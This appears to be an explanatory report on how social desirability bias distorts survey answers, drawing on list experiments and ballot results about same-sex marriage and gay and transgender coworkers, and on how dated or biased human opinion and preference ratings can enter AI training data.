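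A researcher whose data fail the check may still draw the wrong conclusion, because the check tests several assumptions at once and doesn't show which one is false. In Hatz and Randahl's simulations, all respondents counted honestly on the lists, but the data usually failed the check once the group with the opposite bias made up about a quarter of the sample. Hatz and Randahl suspect that some researchers have taken such failures to mean that their list experiment didn't work, and have left the results unpublished.

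They advise deciding in advance which groups might face different pressures and analysing them separately. In the city and country example, an 80% chance of detecting each group's ten-point bias would require about 2,800 people from each group, and the researcher would need to have thought of dividing the sample that way. They also suggest wording the sensitive statement so that at least one of the groups has no reason to misreport, though this isn't always possible.

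### Thirty years of results

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487. Their main analysis covers the 264 that had a matching direct question and a predicted direction of misreporting. The table gives the average difference between the direct and list estimates, using values from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* where the article's text was wrong. A negative number means people understated the view or behaviour when asked directly.

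| Subject | Predicted misreporting | Studies | Average bias (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Understated | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Voting in an election | Overstated | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 9 | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Attitudes to gay people | Understated | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 |
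| Attitudes to gay people | Overstated | 5 | −1.8 | −19 to +14 |
| Opposition to authoritarian rule | Understated | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Support for authoritarian rule | Overstated | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |

Support for authoritarian governments is the only subject in the table with an average above ten points, and people might be imprisoned for answering that question honestly. Across all subjects, the average was −3.5 points when researchers expected understatement and +12 points when they expected overstatement.

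Blair and colleagues had expected people to understate racist views, but the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. They suggest that either the lists didn't make people feel safe or people really do hold the views they report.

The two rows on gay people do not prove that polls on the subject are accurate. The averages are close to zero, but the bias in any one study could be far from it. For questions where researchers expected understatement, the model's 95% range for the bias in a new study runs from −22 to +20 points. The questions also vary widely, from marriage laws to writing graffiti about gay people, and eight of the 16 results in the first row are variants of one item by the same pair of researchers. Because the accepted answer was changing during the years the studies cover, biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

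Many of the experiments were too small. Blair and colleagues calculate that a direct question would probably have been more accurate than 98 of the 264, and that only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect bias reliably. They conclude, more cautiously, that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out for most topics, which still allows for a bias of five points.

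Selective publication could have affected the averages too. Many scholars said they had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and dropped it. Of the 166 experiments with enough data for a standard test of design effects, 160 passed, but researchers may have been less willing to publish or share the ones that failed.

### Comparison with the truth

All these estimates assume the list result is correct. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a validation study, since nobody knows the true figure for most sensitive subjects.

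*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) instead reviews studies that compare each person's survey answers with a record of what that person did, such as a tax file or an electoral roll. Answers to direct questions are very inaccurate on some subjects and accurate on others. Among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time.

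Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that tested list experiments against such records, and neither was encouraging. In one, Kuhn and Vivyan ran list experiments on voting after the 2017 elections in New Zealand and London, then looked up whether respondents had voted. They got definite results for 3,451 people in New Zealand and 2,595 in London.

A list experiment doesn't give individual answers to compare with voting records, so Kuhn and Vivyan used the records to separate actual voters from actual non-voters and calculated the list estimate for each group. The estimated share of non-voters should be zero among the voters and 100% among the non-voters, and any difference from those figures is error.

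Both list experiments gave higher estimates of non-voting than the direct questions did because the lists wrongly counted some voters as non-voters. Non-voters were no more truthful on the lists, and the direct questions produced fewer errors overall. Yet both experiments passed the standard checks, and researchers commonly take higher estimates like these as a sign of greater honesty. In London, Kuhn and Vivyan found evidence that people answering with little effort were an important cause of the miscounting.

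In the other study, *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) surveyed about 3,400 businesses in Uganda about tax evasion and linked their answers to tax records. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, about 18% of the tax evasion that the list method found was false, compared with 5% for direct questions. In a later presentation that included a second round of interviews, Markhof and colleagues concluded that four methods gave very different estimates but were about equally accurate. The differences between methods were roughly ten times as large as the standard errors, so a researcher who used only one method would have been far too confident in the result. Small increases in complexity caused many more mistakes, and it mattered whether the question was about paying tax or not paying it.

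This evidence applies only partly to opinion polls. There is no register of what people privately think about marriage, so no one can run the same test. How often people lie about tax is a poor guide to how often they lie about a moral view, because admitting to tax evasion can lead to a fine. But people can carelessly miscount a list on any subject. Kuhn and Vivyan expect more mistakes in less educated populations than among their respondents, who were relatively well educated. They still think a list can be better than a direct question if the subject is sensitive enough or enough people have something to hide, because the gain in honesty can then outweigh the mistakes.

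Two studies are limited evidence, but they weaken the case for treating the gap between list and direct estimates as a measure of how much people misreport when asked directly. A list estimate may be higher because people answered more honestly or because they miscounted. When the two estimates agree, people may have been honest both times, or the list may have failed to reassure them.

### Other ways to protect an answer

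*Randomized response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance, rather than a count, to hide each person's answer. In one version, each person privately flips a coin. People who get heads answer the question truthfully, and people who get tails say yes regardless. Suppose 20 of 100 people say no. About 50 people should have got heads, including all 20 who said no, so about 30 of those 50 answered yes truthfully, and the estimate is 60%.

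The method depends on people following odd instructions. If ten of the people who get tails say no because they don't want to appear guilty, there are 30 noes and the estimate falls to 40%. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that randomized response performs poorly in many settings when checked against individual records, and some variants have produced negative estimates. In one set of experiments, over 79% of participants said they fully understood the procedure, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them completely anonymous. Elaborate privacy measures can also make a question seem more sensitive.

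Researchers can instead let people answer without telling an interviewer, either on a screen or by putting a ballot in a sealed box. This adds no random noise, so it doesn't reduce precision. Blair and colleagues think such methods may be the best choice when respondents are mainly worried about the interviewer or someone else in the room. They help less when people fear their government, because researchers can often still link answers to names afterwards. In a Norwegian experiment after the 2019 local elections, 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

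## What list experiments and ballots show about same-sex marriage

In 2009, Maine voters decided whether to overturn a new law that let same-sex couples marry. In the last poll before the vote, 40% said they would vote to restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples, and on election day 53% did. The political scientist Richard Powell gives this example in the University of Maine's *UMaine Researcher*. People mark a ballot in private but tell an interviewer what they think, so some opponents of same-sex marriage may have hidden their view from the pollster. If opponents nationwide were doing this, part of the rise in support that Gallup recorded could come from politeness rather than changed opinions.

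### The gap between polls and votes

Polls understated opposition to same-sex marriage in other states as well as Maine. *Social Desirability Bias in Polling on Same-Sex Marriage Ballot Measures* (Powell, 2013) compared polls with results in the states that voted on the issue between 1998 and 2012, and found that opposition was 5 to 7 points higher in the vote than in the polls.

Pew Research Center's *Study: Opposition to same-sex marriage may be understated in public opinion polls* describes how Powell reached this figure. He used 59 polls taken in the last 90 days of 33 races, and adjusted for the share of undecided voters and the time left until the vote. Opponents of same-sex marriage did worse in the vote than in the poll in only nine of the 59 cases. Errors in polls on other measures on the same ballots scattered around zero, so the problem seemed specific to same-sex marriage. Powell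 called this clear evidence of social desirability bias, though not proof.

Dan Hopkins, another political scientist, reported something similar in The American Prospect (2011), using 438 poll questions about ballot measures of all kinds. The polls missed the result by an average of 7.8 points, some too high and some too low. Polls on same-sex marriage bans consistently understated support, by an average of 8.3 points. Immigration restrictions and looser marijuana laws also did better in the vote than in the polls, and people may be embarrassed to admit supporting those as well.

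The gap between polls and ballot results depends heavily on how one counts undecided voters. Egan (2010), in *Findings from a Decade of Polling on Ballot Measures*, collected 167 polls on 32 measures, nearly all of them bans on same-sex marriage. The share of people who said they would vote for a ban was typically seven points below the share who did, while the share who said they would vote against it was close to the actual vote. When Egan divided the undecided voters between the two sides in the same proportions as the decided voters, the gap shrank to about three points, even in the final polls.

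Suppose a ban on same-sex marriage passes by 53% to 47%, and the last poll had 46% in favour, 47% against and 7% undecided. The poll seems to have understated support for the ban by seven points. Without the undecided voters, support was 46 out of 93, or 49.5%, which is only 3.5 points too low. The result could have happened without anyone lying to the pollster, if all the undecided voters chose the ban.

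Egan's result makes it unlikely that large numbers of people falsely claimed to support same-sex marriage, because the polls would then have overstated the vote against the bans. The result fits better with some opponents telling pollsters they were undecided, as Berinsky thinks some opponents of school integration did. It fits equally well with people making up their minds late and mostly choosing the ban, and the poll totals can't distinguish between these two explanations.

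### Other explanations for the gap

Egan looked for signs of social desirability bias and didn't find any. The gap between polls and election results was no larger in states with larger openly gay populations, where Egan expected more pressure to sound tolerant. It shrank between 1998 and 2009, while the country became more tolerant. It was about the same whether a person or a recorded voice asked the questions. In six elections with both kinds of poll, those with human interviewers understated support for the ban by 0.9 points and those with recordings by 1.4 points.

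The comparison with recordings is good evidence, because people have less reason to feel embarrassed in front of a machine. The comparisons across states and years are harder to interpret. In a tolerant state, each opponent has more reason to hide their view, but there are fewer opponents, so total misreporting could be larger or smaller. Powell found a larger gap in states with more Republicans and more highly religious voters. Hawaii's 1998 vote may account for some of the decline over time. Polls there understated support for the measure by about 24 points, the largest error in Egan's data.

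Differences in turnout could produce a gap between polls and votes even if everyone answered honestly. Suppose weekly churchgoers make up 20% of the people in a poll but 28% of voters, and that 80% of them favour a ban, compared with 45% of everyone else. Support for the ban would be 52% in the poll and about 55% in the vote. The same difference in turnout would hardly affect a vote on road bonds, so Powell's comparison with other ballot measures doesn't rule out turnout as the cause.

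Campaigns probably had little to do with it. Egan found that support for the bans grew by about 0.2 points a month during the campaigns, too little to distinguish from no change.

The wording of the ballot may have mattered more, at least in California. Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, passed in November 2008 by 52% to 48%, after polls had shown it losing. *Why Did Californians Pass Proposition 8?* (Lewis and Gossett, 2011) analysed 24 surveys of Californians, some of which asked about both the proposition and same-sex marriage itself. The table shows results from two surveys that asked both, by the Public Policy Institute of California, excluding undecided respondents.

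| 2008 | Would vote for the ban | Oppose same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| August poll | 43% | 52% |
| October poll | 46% | 53% |
| Actual vote | 52% | – |

People's views on same-sex marriage predicted the Proposition 8 result better than what they said about their own vote did. The comparison is rough because more people answered the marriage question than the ballot question. Still, Lewis and Gossett ask why people who pretended to oppose Proposition 8 to look tolerant would admit to opposing same-sex marriage.

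One answer they allow for is that backing the ban may have been more embarrassing. This is plausible, since about 18,000 same-sex couples had already married in California and the ban would take that right away from others. But confusion is a simpler explanation, because people who opposed same-sex marriage had to vote yes on the proposition. In the October poll, 22.5% of people who opposed same-sex marriage said they would vote against the ban, and 14% of people who supported same-sex marriage said they would vote for it. Because more opponents than supporters gave an answer that didn't match their views, the ban's apparent support was about five points too low, which accounts for most of the poll's error.

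In February 2009, after the election, another pollster asked about a measure to *allow* same-sex marriage, so a yes vote was a vote in favor of it. This time 98% of supporters of same-sex marriage and 95% of opponents gave the answer that matched their view.

Some evidence also goes against the confusion explanation. Lewis and Gossett found no clear sign that people's answers matched their views better as the vote approached, although the campaigns were spending about $83 million to inform voters. They call their conclusion tentative. Egan compared states across the country and found that the gap was no larger where people knew less about politics.

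Ballots are private, but they are also an imperfect record of what people think because confused people can vote the wrong way. David Fleischer, who studied internal polls from the campaign against Proposition 8, estimated that 11.4% of voters had voted against their own preference. Without these mistakes, he estimated, the ban would have passed by 54% to 46%.

In California, the question about same-sex marriage worked well, but the question about banning it did not. This is fairly reassuring about Gallup's series, which asks about marriage.

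### List experiments on marriage

*Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk, 2016) describes a list experiment that looked for hidden opposition in a 2013 national online survey. The researchers asked 1,878 people how many policies on a list they supported. The control group's list had President Obama's health reform, a ban on birth control, cuts to food stamps and laws against drunk driving. The treatment group's list also had legal marriage for gay and lesbian couples.

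The control items were well chosen. Nearly everyone supports drunk-driving laws, almost nobody wants to ban birth control, and few people support both Obama's health reform and cuts to food stamps. As a result, more than half of the control group counted exactly two items, and fewer than 8% answered zero or four.

The average count was 1.834 in the control group and 2.436 in the treatment group, so about 60% supported same-sex marriage. Weighted to match the American population, the list estimate was 58.6% and the direct estimate was 56.3%. If people had been exaggerating their support, the list estimate should have been lower than the direct one, but it was slightly higher.

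The weighted list estimate is very uncertain, though, with a 95% interval of 46.7% to 70.4%. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the direct question could have understated support by up to about 15 points or overstated it by up to about 10. Powell's 5 to 7 points fall within that range. The unweighted answers are more precise but less representative. With them, the range is from 12 points of understatement to 5 of overstatement.

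Lax and colleagues argue that their test is better than Powell's because it compares two kinds of answer from the same people, whereas a poll and an election involve different people. But their respondents answered on a computer, with no interviewer to impress, so a telephone poll might have had more bias. Lax and colleagues doubt this because telephone polls in 2013 found average support of 53%, which should have been higher than the online figure if people were exaggerating their support to interviewers.

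Lax and colleagues also split the sample by people's answers to the direct question. If everyone had been honest and counted correctly, the list experiment would have estimated 100% support among people who said yes and 0% among people who said no. The estimates were 93% and 15%. One reading is that some opponents claimed to be supporters and rather more supporters claimed to be opponents, so the errors largely cancelled out.

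Careless counting could produce the same pattern, because random answers pull any list estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents had picked a number at random and everyone else had answered honestly, the two estimates would be 90% and 10%, both well within the margins of error. Lax and colleagues also accept that the pattern may be noise, and point out that people with weak opinions had no "don't know" option and may have answered differently the second time.

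The results by party, region, religion and education are inconclusive. The list experiment gave a higher estimate of support for same-sex marriage than the direct question in every main group, including Democrats and people outside the South, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was among college graduates, whose estimated support was 10 points higher on the list. This came mostly from Republican graduates, who may have felt that their party expected them to oppose same-sex marriage. But with this many comparisons, one was likely to stand out by chance.

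In 2012, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson ran an experiment with 2,516 Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website (*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, 2013). The control group reported how many items on each short list were true for them, then answered the sensitive question directly.

Opposition to same-sex marriage was 19% when people answered directly and 23% in the list experiment. The 4.2-point difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +10. Among Democrats, opposition was 10% when they answered directly and 20% in the list experiment, a significant difference. That would make sense if Democrats were under the most pressure to support same-sex marriage, but a year later Lax and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction among Democrats.

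The participants were also far from typical Americans. Their median age was 26, and only 16% were Republicans. Coffman and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about the difference between the two methods, not about how many Americans hold each view.

In *Two-Sided Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, Díaz, Díez and Dion studied a national survey of 1,200 people in Argentina in 2015, five years after the country legalized same-sex marriage. They expected some people to overstate their support for same-sex marriage and others to understate it. The figures for each group adjust for characteristics such as age and education, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

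| Group | Support, direct question | Support, list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53% (47–58) | 53% (41–61) |
| Men | 63% (58–68) | 44% (26–61) |
| Women | 49% (44–54) | 62% (45–78) |
| Evangelicals | 26% (19–35) | 68% (28–108) |
| Everyone except Evangelicals | 62% (58–65) | 51% (39–64) |

The two methods agree exactly for the whole sample, yet men seem to overstate their support while women and Evangelicals understate it. The earlier example of city and country people would look like this in real data, but the estimates are too noisy to show that it really happened. The survey included only 176 Evangelicals, split between two lists, and the upper end of their interval is an impossible 108%.

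Other results also give reason to doubt the list estimates. Díaz and colleagues had predicted that men would understate their support and women would overstate it, but they found the opposite. The estimates matched their prediction that Evangelicals would understate their support, but also implied that Evangelicals were more supportive of same-sex marriage than other Argentines, which is hard to believe given how actively their churches had campaigned against it.

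### How much bias could remain

Nobody has shown that people answered honestly about same-sex marriage, but any bias was probably modest. An average of the two American list experiments, weighted toward the more precise one, suggests that direct questions overstated support by about three points, with a 95% range from −3 to +9. This estimate is crude because Coffman and colleagues' participants were unrepresentative and the two surveys asked slightly different questions. The result happens to match the three-point gap that Egan found between polls and votes.

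A bias of that size could have mattered in 2013, when 56% of respondents in Lax and colleagues' survey said, in answer to a direct question, that they supported same-sex marriage. Subtracting three points leaves a majority, but subtracting nine leaves 47%. From the list experiment alone, Lax and colleagues could be only 85% confident that most Americans were in favor.

Support in Gallup's poll had reached 71% by 2022. For the true figure to be below half, more than 21% of the whole sample would have had to claim support falsely, and a larger share if any supporters hid their view. Nothing in the ballots or the marriage experiments suggests a bias that large. Subtracting ten points from Gallup's May 2026 figure of 65% would still leave a majority in support.

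The speed of the change is less certain than its direction. If Gallup's 1996 figure was right and its 2022 figure was ten points too high, support rose by 34 points instead of 44, which is still a large increase. The rise would be even smaller if the bias reversed, as in the hypothetical transition earlier. These experiments can't measure a change in bias, because none of the researchers repeated the same marriage list years later. The marriage experiments are also too old to help explain the fall in support since 2022.

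### Comfort with gay and transgender people at work

The evidence of misreporting is stronger on questions about work. When Coffman and colleagues asked their online workers directly whether they would be happy to have an openly lesbian, gay or bisexual manager, 16% said no; the estimate from the list experiment was 27%. The share who did not think discrimination in hiring should be illegal was 14% when asked directly and 25% in the list experiment.

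Two later studies used double lists, which give more precise estimates. Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022), in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, surveyed 1,806 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025), in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, surveyed 4,000 people in Chile in late 2024, three years after same-sex marriage became legal there.

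| Survey | Share who did not agree | Direct question | List | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffman and colleagues, US, 2012 | Would be happy with a gay, lesbian or bisexual manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | 10.8 |
| | Discrimination in hiring over sexual orientation should be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | 10.3 |
| Aksoy and colleagues, US, 2022 | Comfortable with a transgender manager | 19.9% | 27.0% | 7.1 |
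| | The law should ban job discrimination against transgender people | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Listo and colleagues, Chile, 2024 | Comfortable supervising a gay employee | 19.3% | 42.7% | 23.4 |
| | Comfortable working closely with a gay colleague | 18.0% | 33.1% | 15.1 |
| | Comfortable with a gay supermarket cashier | 12.6% | 34.3% | 21.7 |

Even on the lists, most people gave the tolerant answer to every question. But nearly three times as many Chileans expressed discomfort with a gay cashier on the list as when asked directly.

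Mistakes could account for some of these gaps. In all three studies, the tolerant answer adds one to the count. Anyone who types "2" every time without reading the lists adds nothing to the difference between the long and short lists, which makes tolerance look lower than it is. If everyone else was honest, about one American in eleven answering this way would be enough to lower measured comfort with a transgender manager from 80% to 73%. In Chile it would take between 18% and 29% of respondents, depending on the question.

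The American participants in 2022 were probably not that careless, since fewer than 1% of them failed any of the three attention checks. In the published 2017 version of their study, Coffman and colleagues also tested their method with eight harmless statements. Seven showed no significant difference between list and direct answers, which is hard to explain if people were routinely miscounting. In their original experiment, reports of a same-sex sexual experience rose from 17% when people were asked directly to 27% on the list, whereas people typing a fixed number would have made the figure fall.

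The Chilean gaps are larger and less consistent. The two halves of a double list should give roughly the same answer, but the gap ranged from 15 to 35 points for supervising a gay employee and from 7 to 27 for working with a gay colleague, depending on the list and on which characteristics Listo and colleagues adjusted for. All these estimates point in the same direction, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

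As a check on the list results, participants also entered a lottery for about $100 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to a Chilean LGBTQ organisation. About 42% chose to give nothing. According to the lists, this group was less comfortable with gay colleagues than those who gave, and the gap between its list and direct answers was larger. This suggests that the lists picked up a real difference in attitudes, though it doesn't show that the estimated percentages are right.

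Lax and colleagues' second list experiment, from 2011, is the main evidence on the other side. They chose to ask about a law against job discrimination because it had such wide support that opponents should have felt more pressure to hide their views than on marriage. They found 69.5% support on the list and 67.1% when they asked directly, so again there was no sign of exaggeration. But the list estimate came from only 1,187 people, and its 95% interval runs from 51.9% to 87.1%. A ten-point bias like the one Coffman and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed in a study of that size.

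People in the two later surveys also thought others were less tolerant than the lists suggested. Aksoy and colleagues found that Americans underestimated public support for transgender people at work by 28 to 53 percent. In Chile, the average guess about comfort with gay employees and colleagues was below the list estimate. If respondents exaggerated their own tolerance, they may have cared more about what someone in particular, such as the researchers, thought of them than about matching the average citizen.

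Someone can sincerely support legal same-sex marriage and still be uneasy about having a gay manager. So people could have been honest about marriage while hiding how they felt about gay colleagues. Coffman and colleagues' results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the gap was only 6.6 points larger for a gay manager than for marriage, which could be due to chance.

The contrast can't be explained simply by the difference between laws and personal feelings either, because people in that study seemed to exaggerate their support for a law against hiring discrimination about as much as their comfort with a gay manager. A more likely reason is that opposing same-sex marriage was still a respectable position in 2012. Barack Obama had said he was against it when he ran for president four years earlier, and even in October 2013 only 13 states issued marriage licences to same-sex couples.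 Mainstream politicians argued much more rarely that employers should be free to fire people for being gay. An accurate poll on marriage therefore gives an AI developer little assurance that the same people's answers about gay colleagues, collected in the same way, are accurate too.

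## How public opinion and human ratings enter AI training

People's moral opinions can reach a deployed model in at least three ways. Some people take part in public consultations on the principles a developer has written for its models. Others work as raters, judging which of several responses is best. Many more answer ordinary opinion surveys, which researchers may later use to test or steer a model.

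| Route | What people do | What happens to their answers | When the opinion gets its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Comment on principles, or rank responses that illustrate them | The developer may revise its written principles | When people took part |
| Preference data | Choose the better response | A *reward model* learns to predict which response people prefer | When raters made their choices |
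| Opinion survey | Answer questions about the issue itself | Researchers compare a model's answers with people's, or adjust the model to match | When interviewers asked the questions |

Training, testing and release all come after that date, and the model then stays in use for months or years.

### A consultation on written principles

In 2025, OpenAI consulted roughly 1,000 people on its Model Spec without requiring them to read it. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 invented user prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

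Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in these disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting the rest. The company did not take the final proposals back to the participants. It says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

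The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying the Spec had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec.

The consultation's prompts drew on the February 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI published the results that August and changed the text later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says training may lag behind the text. Even a model in use in December 2026 that follows the participants' advice perfectly would be following advice at least 15 months old.

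Participants were also judging how a chatbot should behave, which is different from giving their own view of the issue. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favoured a tone that neither praised nor condemned the practice. Someone who strongly disapproves of polygyny could also want that tone. For a prompt in which a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants favoured a clear moral objection.

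If a consultation produces a rule to present both sides, that rule can survive a large swing in opinion from one side to the other. But people want an AI to be neutral on some questions and to condemn one side on others, and their view of which questions call for neutrality can change too. A consultation in 1996 might well have treated hostility to same-sex couples as one side of a debate, while one in 2022 might well have treated it as a prejudice to challenge.

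### Preference data and reward models

Preference data usually consist of comparisons. Raters see two responses, A and B, and pick one. A reward model gives each response a score $r$, and a common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores into a prediction:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Keswani and colleagues point out that the reward model normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons and stays the same throughout this second stage. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but those comparisons are just as old.

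Suppose A is a wedding speech for two men written like any other, and B is the same speech with a note that some people object to such marriages. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.4 higher than B's. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score will produce A every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. Developers usually limit how much this training can change a model, so real results are less extreme.

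A small change in opinion can therefore matter a great deal or not at all. If support for A has risen from 60% to 66% since the raters made their choices, the chatbot's default is still the one most people want. If it has risen from 48% to 54%, the chatbot still produces B, although most people now want A.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference dataset collected from participants in OpenAI's consultation. It contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for judging responses, such as citing evidence or avoiding a stereotype. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

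Hitzig and colleagues score a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 10. Criteria that participants added were not shown to anyone else, so each has only one rating. If the participant who added a criterion rated it 10, it also has a weight of 10.

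The full dataset keeps disagreements among participants. For the question about polygyny, they wanted the response, on average, to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and also to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to apply, but Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives. When opinion is changing fast, the views it drops could include the one that most people will soon hold.

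The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries, who ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. A given person preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so even with fresh data, a summary of a group's preferences is a weak guide to those of any one member. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, matching about three quarters of the comparisons.

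Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset as an experimental tool for diagnosing models and studying disagreement. It doesn't show which ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. But anyone can download it, and a developer who downloads it in 2030 will get opinions from 2025.

Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, according to Fortune (2026), the model uses a document's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so it doesn't rely solely on human feedback. A developer can find and rewrite an outdated principle, which is easier than changing a preference encoded in a reward model's weights.

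### Surveys and simulated respondents

Researchers can test a model against an opinion survey by asking it the same questions and comparing its answers with the public's. They can also steer the model by instructing it to answer like a particular population or by training it until its answers match that population's.

An old survey is a misleading test of whether a model knows current public opinion. In May 2019, Gallup found 63% support for same-sex marriage. A model that estimated support at 63% would match that poll exactly, but by May 2022 its estimate would have been eight points too low. A model that had kept up with the change would score worse against the 2019 poll.

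By checking each model against several rounds of the World Values Survey, Daryani and colleagues found that the models lagged behind changes in public values.

Their result also bears on *simulated respondents*, which are language models that answer survey questions in place of people. A developer might want to consult a thousand of them every month because they cost far less than human participants. But a model learns about public opinion largely from its training text, much of which is older than the model, some of it by decades. If support moves by two points a year, the lag of 4.5 to 7 years in that study would produce an error of 9 to 14 points.

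Simulating more respondents doesn't help, because they all come from the same model, and naming the year in the prompt helps very little. A developer could put recent poll results into the prompt, but then the new information comes from the poll.

Simulated respondents may still be useful where opinion changes slowly, since the same models had learned a good deal about how countries differ. They are least reliable where opinion changes quickly, which is where a developer would most want new data.

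OpenAI's consultation made more limited use of simulation. A model wrote three of the four responses to each prompt by imitating different points of view. If the range of opinion it imitated was a few years old, people were ranking outdated options, though their written explanations and criteria gave them some chance to point this out.

### What a rater has to gain or lose

Paid raters and consultation participants may also have reasons to misreport their views. A question's sensitivity distorts their answers only if they think a particular person or organisation could learn what they said, prefers a certain answer, and would penalise them for giving a different one.

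**Someone can usually see a rater's answers.** Raters typically work on a screen, with no interviewer to embarrass them, but the company collecting the ratings has a record of them. In OpenAI's consultation, people also explained their rankings in writing, which reveals more than the rankings alone, such as whether someone preferred a blunt response for its style or for its politics. OpenAI then published the data for other researchers to use.

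**Participants may guess what the company wants.** If they know the study is for an AI company, they may assume it prefers polite and inclusive responses. The criteria they rate also offer clues. Someone who sees "avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes" can work out which answer sounds respectable.

**Failing an attention check is mostly embarrassing, but it can also cost participants money.** Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour and excluded sessions in which people failed a check. Their checks were fair because anyone reading carefully could pass, whatever their moral views. In each check, one of the two patients would gain no years of life from a kidney and was certain to reject it.

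A company that judged raters by how often they agreed with one another would give them a much stronger incentive to choose the answer they expect others to choose. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and half of the rest choose A to protect their record. Reported support for A would then be 80%. When opinion is changing, the first raters to adopt the new view would look careless, and the company might stop hiring them just as their view was becoming typical.

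Some raters, however, are asked to apply the company's guidelines rather than report their own views. A rater who disagrees with a guideline but follows it is doing the job correctly, so it would be a mistake to treat these ratings as a sample of public opinion.

The risk of sensitivity bias also depends on the subject. Participants in Coffman and colleagues' study seemed to hide some hostility to gay managers and to laws against hiring discrimination, but there was only weak evidence that they misreported their views on same-sex marriage. The prompt about avoiding hiring women is closer to the questions about gay managers and hiring laws. A participant who sympathised with the manager in that prompt had good reason to rate the moral objection highly anyway.

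A developer could look for this bias with a list experiment, by asking participants how many of several chatbot behaviours they would want. With 1,000 participants, though, comparing the list with a direct question would reliably detect only biases above about 16 points. The result would also be hard to use, because a reward model learns from individual choices and a list experiment gives only an estimate for the group. A developer might learn that support for a response is ten points too high, but not which ratings are false.

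### Lasting change and inconsistency

Honest raters can also contradict themselves. *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, measured how often this happens and how it affects models trained on the answers.

The study recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. In each session, people saw 60 pairs of patients and chose one patient from each pair. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

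Only 132 of the 404 people in the results completed all five sessions. People changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when there were more trade-offs. People who took more facts into account were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide, though that link was weaker.

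Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see whether people's priorities were changing. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time explained very little of the disagreement.

Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions about kidneys went on. Their choices would look the same whether they had worked out what really mattered to them or had grown tired of reading.

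This inconsistency made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on how steady their answers were and on how steady their fitted models were. On both measures, 147 people were steady and 153 were unsteady. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on half of everyone's choices pooled together, had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in both groups.

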